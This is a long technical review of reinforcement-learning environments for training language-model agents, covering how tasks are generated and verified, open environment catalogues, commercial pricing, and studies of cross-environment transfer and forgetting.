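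Builders can recover some of this material by generating the missing parts. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) describes Scale-SWE, a project that used language-model agents to turn a million selected pull requests into tasks. When the original programmers had not written a suitable test, an agent wrote one. A model-written test may grade solutions incorrectly, so it needs to be checked too.

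A task can also fail because it is impossible. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LegoEnv*, give the example of an application that lacks a tool the task requires. Only 71.6% of their automatically built environments were solvable at first. They had assembled the environments from reusable parts (the user's intent, the rules, the data and the server), so correcting one part could repair every environment that contained it. One round of repairs raised the solvable share to 88.3%. Repairing shared parts takes less work than discarding faulty environments one at a time, although a mistake in a shared part can presumably spread just as widely. The collection has 5,465 verified environments across 223 applications, and imitation training on it raised one Qwen model's score on the AutomationBench test from 16% to 32%.

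Some tasks are solvable but too easy, for instance because the repository's history still contains the fix. At the start of each attempt, Scale-SWE's containers run commands that remove information about future changes. The prompt SWE-smith uses to request deliberate mistakes rules out syntax errors because they are easy to spot.

Builders can easily keep benchmark tasks out of a collection when they know where the benchmark came from. Yang and colleagues could exclude SWE-bench's 12 repositories by name, but they could not exclude tasks that resemble the benchmark this way.

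Whether a task is informative depends on the model being trained, so builders can't judge it once for all models. Tasks that suit a public model may be too easy for a laboratory's newer one. *EnvHarness* (2026) proposes adding a programmable layer to an existing environment. The layer changes what the model faces based on the task and the model's current behaviour, but leaves the underlying environment unchanged. Reinforcement learning with the layer gave results up to 6.5 points better than with the original environments.

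An experiment by Yang and colleagues gives little support for using difficulty ratings to choose training data. They trained a model on 1,699 human judgements to rate tasks as easy, medium or hard. The ratings did reflect difficulty, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 58.6% of the easy tasks, 41.0% of the medium ones and 17.0% of the hard ones. They then built four training sets of 500 successful attempts each, with average difficulties of 2, 4, 6 and 8 on a scale where easy counts as 1 and hard as 9. Models trained on these sets scored 12.4%, 10.8%, 13.6% and 12.2% respectively on SWE-bench Verified.

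These scores show no trend. The benchmark has 500 tasks, so chance would typically shift a score near 12% by about 1.5 points, and the experiment could have missed a small effect. It used imitation, and every set contained the same number of successes, so the result isn't evidence against choosing tasks for reinforcement learning by the current model's pass rate. It does suggest that a task isn't a better training example just because a rater considers it hard.

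How a bug was created seems to have mattered more. Yang and colleagues compared training on 507 successful attempts from each of four methods. The score was 5.7% with bugs that a language model introduced deliberately, and 8.6% to 9.2% with random changes, rewritten functions and undone pull requests. The deliberate bugs had passed the test-breaking filter most often, and Claude had 802 successes on 1,000 of them, the most for any method. Choosing the method that produced the most usable tasks would therefore have meant choosing the one with the lowest score.

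### Open collections

Companies and researchers have published collections that anyone can use. Prime Intellect opened one of the best known in August 2025. Its announcement, *Environments Hub* (2025), described environments up to then as fragmented, closed and hard to share. The company paid outside developers bounties to build environments and ran a residency that attracted over 500 applicants. The company's *Scaling Our Open-Source Environments Program* (2025) reports more than 400 environments and evaluations after two months. Its *Introducing Lab* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the hub had over 1,000 environments from more than 250 creators, with over 100,000 downloads.

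Meta and Hugging Face introduced the OpenEnv interface in *Building the Open Agent Ecosystem Together* (2025). A committee including Meta's PyTorch group, NVIDIA, Prime Intellect and Hugging Face has coordinated the project since June 2026. Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* (2026) calls OpenEnv "a protocol layer, not a reward framework", meaning that each environment's author remains responsible for its grader. Plans at that time included automatic checks of an environment's quality and how much it contributes to learning.

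Hugging Face's curated OpenEnv catalogue lists 35 environments and two community suites. The environments include chess, Atari games, web browsing, financial questions, a three-dimensional driving simulator, and a program that tests connections by repeating messages back. One of the suites, RLVE Gym, contains 400 environments that each generate reasoning problems of adjustable difficulty.

*AgentGym* (2024), an earlier research project, combines a platform of varied environments, a benchmark called AgentEval, and sets of recorded attempts for models to imitate, called AgentTraj.

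NVIDIA's NeMo Gym comes closest to showing what a developer trained on. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, the company added more than 70 environments in version 0.3.0 and published those it had used to train its Nemotron 3 Ultra model, along with their data. NVIDIA now puts the total at over 100. Its main table lists 78, of which only 11 come under agentic tool use. One of these is an office assistant with 27 tools, five databases and 690 tasks. Many of the other 67 pose a mathematics, science or general-knowledge question and grade the answer. About three quarters of the 78 also have a benchmark version.

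Adding these totals together would not give the size of the open supply, because the catalogues overlap. NeMo Gym can run OpenEnv environments directly, and both catalogues include Reasoning Gym, a library of puzzles. NeMo Gym counts that library as one environment, although it has more than 100 kinds of task.

Running so many environments at once creates another source of bad data. The Agentic AI Foundation recounts that OpenEnv maintainer Sergio Paniego was training a model to paint watercolours by writing code when he found that a timeout or an unavailable scorer returned a reward of zero, as if the painting were bad. He changed the program to leave such attempts out of the training group. NVIDIA reports fixing a similar fault at a larger scale, in which connections silently turned attempts into zeros when 300 to 1,500 were running together.

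### Who builds for the laboratories, and at what price

Most of what the leading laboratories buy is private. The best account of this market comes from 18 people whom Barber and Denain consulted, apparently around the winter of 2025–26. They describe four kinds of producer. Specialized startups build only environments. Older data suppliers such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data, can quickly find staff for a large project. Laboratories also have their own teams, which lets them avoid paying a supplier's margin and keep their training priorities secret. One founder had recently seen "substantially more in-housing". The fourth kind is companies such as Salesforce, which know their own products best. Several have announced partnerships with laboratories, and Barber and Denain think these probably often include work on environments or tasks.

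Mathematics and coding environments remain the most plentiful. Mathematics may now be shrinking, and one founder said its tasks are easy to make but transfer less well to other abilities. Demand for coding remains strong, but buyers increasingly want environments that reproduce a programmer's working setup, with an issue tracker and an editor as well as a repository. Interviewees expected the fastest growth in office work and also saw more interest in long tasks that involve several applications.

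Their prices were as follows:

| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000; rarely $20,000 for complex software engineering |
| Simple copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price |
| A laboratory's contract with one supplier | Often six or seven figures per quarter |

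Some of these figures have more support than others. Several interviewees agreed on the range for a task, and two founders independently gave the same multiple for exclusivity. The $300,000 figure comes from one person, and the $20,000 figure for a website comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

SWE-smith's tasks cost less than three cents each, thousands of times less than these, partly because they reuse code and tests that volunteers had already written. A buyer who wants tasks involving expense reports in a particular accounting program has to pay someone to build the environment and work out what a correct report is. One copy of a website can serve many tasks, so a $20,000 copy used for 200 tasks adds $100 to the cost of each. Exclusivity costs a buyer about what the seller would earn from four or five ordinary sales. Without it, competing laboratories can train on the same environment.

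Paying more for well-made tasks can make sense because training on them is also expensive. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, a company that builds environments, that a laboratory spends about $2,400 on computing for each task it trains on. A faulty task bought for $200 could therefore waste about $2,400 of computing.

One researcher complained that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website", meaning that builders have a language model write a copy of a website and barely check it. The researcher considered many existing environments useless for this reason. Checking that tasks can be solved would not necessarily catch the problem. A copy of an online shop can have a working checkout and an accurate grader but a search box that behaves unlike any real one, and a model that trains there learns to use the odd search box. Suppliers find experts fairly easily but struggle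 to supervise them, and worry, among other things, that contractors hand the work to a language model.

The largest figure for spending on environments comes from The Information, which reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in the following year. Even that amount would be small compared with computing costs. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026.

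Investors have continued to back suppliers since then. Bespoke Labs, a startup that simulates whole firms, including their codebases, support tickets, email and Slack threads, raised $40 million (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). In October 2026 another startup, Plato, raised $16 million to build simulated jobs, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*. Both sums are investments in suppliers, so they don't show how much laboratories now spend on environments.

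## What happens when models train on more, and more varied, environments

In 2025, Mechanize, a company that sells environments, argued for training on many of them by comparison with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Earlier language models usually needed further training for each new task. GPT-3, trained on a much larger and more varied corpus, could often pick up a task from a few examples in its instructions. Mechanize expected the same of reinforcement learning, predicting that training across thousands of environments would produce models that adapt quickly to new tasks. This forecast is based on an analogy, and Mechanize would profit if laboratories acted on it.

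Older evidence comes from Procgen, a set of 16 video games that OpenAI researchers published in 2020. It can generate as many levels of each game as a researcher wants. Agents trained on a few levels played those well but did badly on new ones. They needed hundreds or thousands of levels before they did well on levels they had not seen, presumably because at that point learning to play is easier than memorizing every level. But all the levels of a game share its rules, so the result doesn't show whether training on more levels helps agents play new games.

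### Attempts, tasks and environments

In the position paper *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) base their argument on a similar distinction. A developer who wants more training data can collect more attempts at the same tasks, write more tasks for the same environment, or add environments with different rules. For an environment $E$, task $x$ and attempt $\tau$, these steps widen the distributions $p(\tau \mid E, x)$, $p(x \mid E)$ and $p(E)$ respectively. They argue that more attempts and more tasks mainly make a model better under one set of rules, and that to cope with unfamiliar rules, it has to practise working out new ones.

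They also define when two environments really differ. Let $z_{1:H}$ be the record of the first $H$ steps, including what the model observes, what it does and what feedback it gets. The distance between environments $E$ and $E'$ is

$$d(E, E') = \sup_{\pi \in \Pi} D\big(P(z_{1:H} \mid \pi, E),\ P(z_{1:H} \mid \pi, E')\big),$$

where $\Pi$ is a set of ways of acting, $D$ measures the difference between two probability distributions, and $\sup$ selects the way of acting that reveals the largest difference. A copy of a shop rewritten in another programming language, with the same buttons and responses, is at distance zero from the original and adds no variety. A shop whose refunds need a manager's approval is at some distance from one that grants them at once. The measure would be hard to compute for real software.

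### More tasks in the same world

If the argument is right, adding tasks of one kind should stop helping fairly soon. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found this with programming-contest problems. When Qwen3-8B Base was trained on either 25,000 or 81,000 real problems, its scores on new coding problems and on mathematics levelled off early, and the larger set gave little extra improvement. Adding 20,000 generated problems to the 25,000 real ones, without lengthening the training, gave better scores than the 81,000 on most of the coding measures.

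Endless Terminals, a collection of command-line tasks by Gandhi and colleagues, is a larger test of the same approach. A program picks a category, a level of complexity and a scenario at random, and a language model writes a task from them. The model then builds the container, with up to three tries, and writes the final tests, which must fail before any work has been done. OpenAI's o3 model attempts each task 16 times, and tasks it never solves are dropped. This removes about half the candidates and leaves 3,255 tasks. The files and goals vary, but every task takes place in a Linux shell, so in Zhang and colleagues' terms the collection adds tasks rather than environments.

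Gandhi and colleagues trained three models with PPO and tested them on new tasks from their own generator, tasks from the OpenThoughts-Agent project, and Terminal-Bench 2.0. One model, a version of Qwen3-8B, was trained before PPO on 15,000 attempts by a stronger model, GLM-4.6.

| Model | New tasks from the same generator | OpenThoughts-Agent tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.0% → 18.2% | 0.0% → 1.0% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
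| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.7% → 53.3% | 3.9% → 8.5% | 2.2% → 3.4% |
| Qwen3-8B with warm start | 42.6% → 59.0% | 9.7% → 10.2% | 1.1% → 6.7% |

Each of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks is worth 1.1 points. Qwen2.5-7B gained more than 42 points on tasks from the generator it had trained on, but only about one task on the benchmark. The model with the warm start gained about five tasks. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that imitation gives reinforcement learning a better starting point. That is plausible, but the model with the warm start also belongs to a newer generation than the other two, and Gandhi and colleagues did not train a Qwen3-8B without the warm start for comparison.

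Terminal-Bench uses a Linux shell, as training did, so unfamiliar rules can't explain the weak transfer. Its tasks are longer and cover more specialized subjects. The test allowed 64 turns, compared with 16 in training. Of the tasks the best model never solved, it got stuck repeating the same commands on 39% and ran out of turns on 26%, with some overlap. On about half, it stopped early with a wrong solution, often in fields such as cryptanalysis or bioinformatics. After the first error, 49% of the commands in successful attempts were distinct, compared with 18% in stuck attempts.

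The generated tasks gave the models little practice at this kind of work. The filter had removed every task o3 could not solve, and o3 solved about half of the remaining tasks 16 times out of 16. Gandhi and colleagues, who work at Stanford and Microsoft Research and don't sell environments, say the tasks resemble programming puzzles more than the vague requests people make of assistants.

Training on a single environment gave better results in another study. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, trained GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion parameters, in the simulated support department of a computer parts shop. The environment has over 2,500 records, 23 tools and 1,000 training tasks. Experts wrote a list of criteria for each task, and the reward was the share of criteria that a second model judged the answer to meet. After one pass through the tasks, the model's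 score on 150 held-out tasks rose from 25.37% to 36.76%. The held-out tasks were a random sample from the same environment, so the increase doesn't show whether the model got better at using other software.

The outside benchmarks are more informative:

| Benchmark | Before | After | Closeness to the training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, retail part | 68.7% | 76.1% | Very close: customer service for a shop, with a database and a policy |
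| BFCL, single function calls | 91.5% | 93.5% | Fairly close: choosing a function and its parameters |
| BFCL, several calls at once | 91.0% | 95.5% | Fairly close |
| Toolathlon | 18.8% | 25.6% | More distant: 108 long tasks in 32 applications |

BFCL, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, tests whether a model calls the right functions with the right parameters. Toolathlon's tasks include managing server software and grading coursework, so the gain of about seven tasks there is the best evidence here for a general improvement. The trained model also became more reliable, solving 17.6% of the tasks in all three runs, up from 9.3%. It took 33.2 turns per task instead of 27.9, and the researchers think it used the extra tool calls to check its work. They break down the trained model's score by type of task but not the original model's, so it isn't clear which types of task improved. They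 also report only the retail part of τ²-bench, the part closest to their own environment.

All six authors work at Surge AI, which built Corecraft and sells training data and environments to laboratories. They credit the gains to varied tasks, expert criteria and realistic work, but they did not train on a version that lacked any of these and leave such comparisons to future work. GLM 4.6 is also about 45 times the size of the largest model that Gandhi and colleagues trained, which may matter more than anything about the tasks.

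### More kinds of environment

The cleanest test of variety keeps the number of problems fixed. Sancaktar and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B Base on 20,000 generated problems of one kind, and separately on 5,000 problems of each of four kinds. In the single-kind run, the model had to write a function from a description and some example inputs and outputs. In the mixed run, it also had to find an input that produces a given output, predict a function's output, and find a valid input that makes a function fail its test.

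Both models were then tested on coding and mathematics. The mixed training gave clearly better results in mathematics, which neither model had trained on. In coding, it gave slightly worse results on the first attempt but better results when the model had several attempts. Training on a single kind of problem made the model better at easy coding problems but worse at medium ones, and the mixed training avoided this trade-off. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 20,000 mixed problems led to better mathematics scores than training it on 25,000 real contest problems.

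Mathematics is fairly distant from the training material, and the researchers, mostly at Meta, don't sell environments. But the four environments are more like four types of exercise than four worlds, since each requires a single answer about a short program. The benefit might also have come from one particular exercise rather than from having four, because predicting a function's output requires careful step-by-step calculation, which could by itself help with mathematics. Training on 20,000 problems of that kind alone would help settle the question.

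Three other groups built collections that are much closer to what the laboratories buy. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model*, started with the names of 100 popular websites and had GPT-5 invent 1,000 applications, each with ten tasks, a database, about 35 tools and a grader. This cost about $57 per 100 applications. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-World*, started from descriptions of real tools and products, and had a language model search the web for data to fill the databases. Song, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvScaler*, had a model read existing collections of tasks, infer what software each task would need, and write it. All three trained Qwen3-8B, among other models:

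| | Wang and colleagues | Dong and colleagues | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments used in training | 526 | 1,978 | 191 |
| Warm start | None | 40,000 attempts by a ByteDance model | About 9,000 attempts by a larger Qwen3 model |
| Function calls (BFCL) | 53.8% → 65.9% | 40.4% → 51.4% | 28.9% → 41.9% (multi-turn part only) |
| Customer service (τ-bench or τ²-bench) | 26.4% → 33.5% | 26.2% → 54.6% | 38.2% → 44.8% |
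| Other tool use | MCP-Universe: 6.7% → 11.2% | MCP-Mark: 2.4% → 8.9% | ACEBench-Agent: 60.0% → 72.5% |

*Agent-World* gives 61.8% rather than 54.6%. The 61.8% averages only retail and telecom tasks, whereas the averages for the untrained model and the rival models also include airline tasks.

Each of these groups was promoting its own collection of environments and chose its own benchmarks and test software, though none sells environments as its business. Wang and colleagues work at the data company Snowflake and the University of North Carolina, Dong and colleagues at ByteDance and Renmin University of China, and Song and colleagues at Renmin.

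The benchmarks' environments are new to the model, but they work in the same way as the training environments. In both, the model calls named tools that read and change stored records. The subjects overlap too, since the invented applications of Wang and colleagues include shopping and travel, and τ²-bench has a shop and an airline. To check whether such overlap mattered, Song and colleagues ranked their environments by how similar their descriptions were to BFCL's, then trained one model on the most similar half and another on the least similar half. The two models' scores differed only slightly, and both were well above the untrained model's. This is good evidence that a shared subject was not necessary for the improvement, but familiarity with the form of the tasks, which both halves shared with the benchmark, may still have contributed.

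Retests by rival groups show how much the form can matter. Wang and colleagues tested the model that Song and colleagues had trained, and Dong and colleagues tested both groups' models:

| Version of Qwen3-8B | BFCL, tested by Wang and colleagues | BFCL, tested by Dong and colleagues | τ²-bench, tested by Wang and colleagues | τ²-bench, tested by Dong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 53.8% | 40.4% | 26.4% | 26.2% |
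| Trained by Wang and colleagues | 65.9% | 40.0% | 33.5% | 34.4% |
| Trained by Song and colleagues | 36.8% | 47.6% | 39.4% | 37.9% |

The two groups disagree about which training helped on BFCL. They used different versions of the benchmark, but this doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because their results also conflict on the "non-live" tasks, which both versions contain. Wang and colleagues had adapted the benchmark to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, which their training environments also use. The model had to make every call through two general-purpose tools, one that lists the available functions and one that calls them. In this setup, training raised its score on the non-live tasks from 59.6% to 80.4%. When Dong and colleagues tested the same model, it scored 90.2% both with and without the training. Much of its BFCL gain therefore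 seems to have come from learning to work through a particular interface.

The customer-service gains are better supported. Both groups of testers found an improvement of 7 to 8 points from Wang and colleagues' environments and 12 to 13 points from Song and colleagues'. Wang and colleagues say the tasks Song and colleagues started from may overlap with τ²-bench, which would explain some of the larger gain. Wang and colleagues' own environments involve no conversation with a customer, so the smaller gain is fairly good evidence that tool skills carry over to a somewhat different setting.

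Results on tasks less like the training environments are mixed. Dong and colleagues report that their 8-billion-parameter model also improved at repairing software, using a terminal and searching the web, without getting worse at mathematics. But its 40,000 warm-start examples came from a stronger model, so some of the improvement may come from imitating that model. Song and colleagues' model did worse than the untrained Qwen3-8B on SWE-bench Verified and the first version of Terminal-Bench.

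Training on varied environments can add very little if other parts of the training are wrong. Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the same environments in several ways. The model scored 54.9% on BFCL before this training and 64.5% after training with their full method. The full method's grader combines database checks with a model's judgement, and the score was only 55.7% when they used database checks alone. It was 55.4% when they kept the full grader but let the model see the whole history of each attempt instead of the last few turns.

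### Diminishing returns

Wang and colleagues also trained the 4-billion-parameter model on 10, 100 and 526 environments. Training on 10 made it much worse, which they attribute to overfitting. Training on 100 brought a large improvement, and training on 526 improved it somewhat further. The pattern matches the one in Procgen, but here the environments differed in their tools and databases.

The other two groups found diminishing returns from adding environments. In supervised training by Song and colleagues, the first 20 environments brought the largest improvement. Dong and colleagues increased the number of environments from 0 to 1,978, and the average score on four parts of their benchmarks rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. The increases were large between 10 and 100 environments and between 100 and 500, but smaller after that.

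This average starts at the untrained model's score, so the curve seems to include the effect of the warm start as well as that of variety. About half of the total increase comes from web search, one of the four parts, which rose from 7% to 47%.

The flattening is also less discouraging than it seems, because going from 10 to 100 environments is more than three doublings, while going from 500 to 1,978 is only about two. Even if every doubling helped equally, each additional environment would help less than the one before. But a buyer who pays per environment cares about the return on the next one, which falls whether or not every doubling helps equally.

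The slowdown has several possible causes. Dong and colleagues suggest that the early environments supply the most important missing patterns of interaction, while later ones fill in details. The training budget may also be too small. Dong and colleagues used about 5,000 tasks for reinforcement learning, or two to three per environment with the full collection. Small models may be unable to do the harder tasks. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, each model failed every attempt at 24% to 28% of its training tasks, so it could learn from those tasks only through partial credit and penalties for badly formed calls.

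The environments may also be less varied than their number suggests. Wang and colleagues found no duplicate functions between their applications, and the range of topics kept growing as they added more. But they had selected applications in which users create, read, update and delete records. A thousand such applications can differ in every name and table and still reward much the same habits. Zhang and colleagues' measure counts them all as different environments because their tools respond differently, but it doesn't show whether a difference requires a new skill.

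These curves come from models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and larger models might keep benefiting from added environments for longer. The companies that train larger models have published little evidence on this question. Wang and colleagues note that DeepSeek built thousands of environments for its V3.2 model but released neither the environments nor the system that made them. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the training with a tenth as many environments and compare the results. Anyone with enough computing power could try that comparison with the environments NVIDIA published for Nemotron 3 Ultra.

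### Choosing environments by the model's weaknesses

If most new environments teach a model little, a developer might do better to choose ones that target what the model can't yet do. The idea is older than language-model agents. *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (2026) traces it to systems such as POET, from 2019, which repeatedly altered its environments as its agents improved, and moved agents between them. Recent systems do something similar for language models. For example, Shen and colleagues' system generates new terminal tasks from existing ones while adjusting their difficulty and variety.

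After the main training, Dong and colleagues gave their model new tasks in environments set aside for diagnosis. A second model read the failed attempts, identified the weakest environments and wrote guidelines for new tasks that would exercise the missing skills. The first model then trained on those tasks, and the researchers repeated the process. Two rounds raised the 14-billion-parameter model from 52.4% to 55.8% on BFCL and from 29.5% to 38.1% on the database part of MCP-Mark. Song and colleagues' model also improved on the same benchmarks, from 47.6% to 50.0% and from 9.5% to 15.1%. In every case the second round helped less than the first. The researchers did not run equally long rounds with randomly chosen tasks, so extra training alone might explain some of the improvement.

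*EnvHarness* includes the missing comparison, although for a different kind of learning. To expose a weakness, its programmable layer might hide an object that the model usually finds in plain sight, or refuse a code submission until the model has run the tests. The researchers, most of them at Google, did not change the model's weights in this experiment. They extracted short written lessons from its attempts and gave it those lessons when it worked on new tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Without any lessons it solved 47.7%. Lessons from 300 environments gave these results:

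| Source of the 300 environments | Score on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| Generated by SWE-smith | 50.4% |
| Original benchmark environments | 52.1% |
| Environments adapted to the model's weaknesses | 54.8% |

With 300 environments, the adapted set was still producing gains, while gains from the other two sources had leveled off. But its advantage over the original environments was 2.7 points, about as much as repeated runs of one method typically varied in the study's main experiment on the same benchmark. Adapting an environment also requires extra attempts to diagnose the model and check the change, so using the same number of environments doesn't mean using the same amount of computing. All three sources provided practice for that benchmark, so the comparison measures improvement on familiar tasks.

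In a separate experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning in the adapted environments. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, the model then completed 87.9% of tasks of familiar types, compared with 81.4% after training in the original environments. On unfamiliar types, it completed 88.8% with the adapted environments and 89.6% with the originals. Targeting the model's weaknesses helped only with the types of task it had practised.

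## How far training in one environment carries over to others

The most direct way to measure transfer is to train a model in one environment and test it in others. Xi and colleagues did this with five environments and two sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of models from 2024. Four of the environments are the online store WebShop, the crafting game TextCraft, the simulated household ALFWorld and the grid world BabyAI. In the fifth, SearchQA, the model answers questions with the help of a search engine. Each run started from the untrained model and used one environment. For the larger model, with 7 billion parameters, the scores changed by these numbers of points:

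| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 | +4.7 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | +14.9 | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | +47.3 | +4.9 | +11.0 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +65.4 | +5.9 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | +21.8 | −3.2 |
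| Score before training | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | |

On average, the model gained about 41 points in the environment it had trained in and about 3 points in each of the others. The smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, gained 51 and 3. (One of the study's summary figures doesn't match its individual scores, so these averages come from the scores.)

Most of the held-out gain comes from BabyAI, where training in any one of the other four environments improved the score, by 10.6 points on average. Without BabyAI as a test, the average held-out gain is 1.7 points. BabyAI shows the model a list of valid actions at every turn, so a model might do better there just because it has learned to reply in the required form. ALFWorld gives much less help. It returns "Nothing happens" after every invalid action, and training in other environments lowered the score there by 1.4 points on average.

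The largest gain in an unfamiliar environment was 18.5 points in WebShop after training in SearchQA. Xi and colleagues' example attempts suggest that the model learned a general habit of writing better search queries. The untrained model pasted the shopper's whole instruction into the search box and got a page of irrelevant products, while the trained model searched for the key details and found the right item. But training in WebShop raised the SearchQA score by only 2 points, so two environments that both involve searching don't necessarily help each other equally.

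Skills carried over far better between tasks in the same environment. When Xi and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model only on WebShop's easy tasks, its score on the hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5, close to the 81.4 it reached after training on the hard tasks. Across the five environments, training on easy tasks improved scores on hard tasks by 64% to 94% as much as training on the hard tasks did. A good score on new or harder tasks from the training environment therefore doesn't reliably predict how well a model will do in other environments.

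### When training makes a model worse elsewhere

Liu and colleagues found losses, whereas Xi and colleagues had mostly found small gains. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 150 steps in one of four environments and tested it in the other three, with three runs per setting. The environments were WebShop, ALFWorld, the simulated laboratory SciWorld, and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target and can get it permanently stuck. The table shows the results with a warm start, which covered every environment except Sokoban.

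| Trained in | Change there (points) | Average change in the other three (points) | Characters in an average state | Steps in an average attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | +20.2 | −2.2 | 2,851 | 43.5 |
| Sokoban | +35.7 | −3.7 | 3,114 | 44.0 |
| WebShop | +28.7 | −4.7 | 3,063 | 33.9 |
| ALFWorld | +60.6 | −6.7 | 1,572 | 42.0 |

All twelve held-out scores fell, so an environment with "better transfer" in this study is one that did less damage.

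Both studies trained models in ALFWorld and then tested them in WebShop. Xi and colleagues' larger model gained 5.7 points, while Liu and colleagues' warm-started model lost 7.8. One possible reason is that Liu and colleagues' model had already practised in WebShop, so training elsewhere could weaken that skill. A model new to WebShop could still learn basics such as the reply format from practice in any environment. This is only a guess, because the two studies also used different models and training settings.

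Liu and colleagues settled on two properties of the environments that went with smaller losses. One is how much information each state contains, measured in characters, and the other is how long a plan the tasks require, measured in steps per attempt. SciWorld and Sokoban have long attempts and fairly long states. WebShop has long states but shorter attempts, and ALFWorld has short states.

Four environments are too few to establish such a pattern, and the researchers call the evidence indicative rather than conclusive. Their measure of planning counts every failed attempt as 50 steps, the maximum, so it partly measures how often the model fails.

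A simpler possible explanation for these results is that a model forgets more when it learns more. ALFWorld produced the largest gain and the largest losses, and SciWorld produced the smallest of both. To test this, the researchers trained the model for longer in Sokoban and SciWorld. The gain in Sokoban grew to 68 points, more than ALFWorld's 61, but the average loss elsewhere was 4.7 points, compared with ALFWorld's 6.7. The amount learned therefore doesn't fully explain the losses, but it seems to contribute, because the extra training increased the average loss for both environments and removed Sokoban's advantage over WebShop.

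Realism mattered less than one might expect. SciWorld requires the same kinds of manipulation as ALFWorld, in a laboratory instead of a house. Yet training in ALFWorld cut the SciWorld score from 18% to 10%, while training in Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, cut it only to 13%. In the other direction, *State2State* (2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning on SciWorld's tasks helped little in ALFWorld. A training objective based on target states collected by exploring the environment helped more after the same number of steps. None of these experiments compares realistic and unrealistic versions of the same environment, which would test the effect of realism better.

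### Irrelevant detail and written reasoning

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of information directly by lengthening the states without changing the actions or rewards. In about half the training attempts, they added text that had nothing to do with the goal, such as a remark that the wall is painted blue.

Held-out scores were higher with the added text than without it in 11 of 15 comparisons, and the average change across all 15 was +2.8 points. For example, after training in WebShop, the warm-started model scored 25.8% in ALFWorld with the added text and 17.0% without it. This is stronger evidence than the ranking of four environments because the researchers changed only the added text. But in 14 of the 15 comparisons, the model still did worse than before training, so the added text mostly made the decline smaller.

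The content of the extra text might also matter. The researchers suggest, among other things, putting a monitor in the ALFWorld household that displays a random page from WebShop. If a model trained with such pages does better in WebShop, it may be because it has seen the shop's pages rather than because it had more to read.

Written reasoning before each action made a bigger difference. After training in ALFWorld, the warm-started model scored 30.5% in WebShop with reasoning and 1.0% without it. Reasoning also gave higher scores in most of the other held-out comparisons, and the exceptions were mainly tests in Sokoban. A developer who looked only at the training environment might have dropped the reasoning, since training in Sokoban improved the score there by 60.7 points without reasoning and by 35.7 with it.

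Liu and colleagues think a model that acts without reasoning learns brittle shortcuts. However, they turned reasoning off during both training and testing, and they don't report how the original models do without it. Some of the difference may arise because an unfamiliar shop is hard to use without reasoning.

An environment's usefulness may also depend on the habits it trains. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) proposes that reinforcement learning improves transfer by shaping reusable ways of combining skills a model already has. Its training method used fewer than 30% of the environments in the TMax collection and increased the gains from reinforcement learning on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by an average of 30%. The result covers models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and suggests that developers can sometimes get more transfer from fewer environments.

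### Forgetting, order and mixtures

A developer who wants a model to work in several environments can train it in each one in turn, but later training may overwrite what the model learned earlier. Xi and colleagues tested this with the 7-billion-parameter model on all 20 ordered pairs of their environments. After the second stage, the score in the first environment was only 2.0 points lower on average. The largest drop was 9.3 points, in TextCraft after training in SearchQA.

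The two-stage model did better than the model trained only in the second environment in just 5 of the 20 pairs, and it was 2.3 points worse on average. For example, the model reached 88.8 in BabyAI when it trained only there, but 75.6 when it had trained in ALFWorld first. The researchers nevertheless conclude that the second stage works as well as training in that environment alone, or better. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) reports that when a model trained on two reasoning domains in sequence, training in the second typically reduced performance in the first, and training in the first could limit what the model learned in the second.

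The model seems to have retained skills better when it had practised them thoroughly. BabyAI training alone cut its WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. When the model had already trained in WebShop, BabyAI training left that score almost unchanged, at 86.4. Training in SearchQA first also gave some protection, with BabyAI training then lowering the WebShop score only from 47.1 to 44.4.

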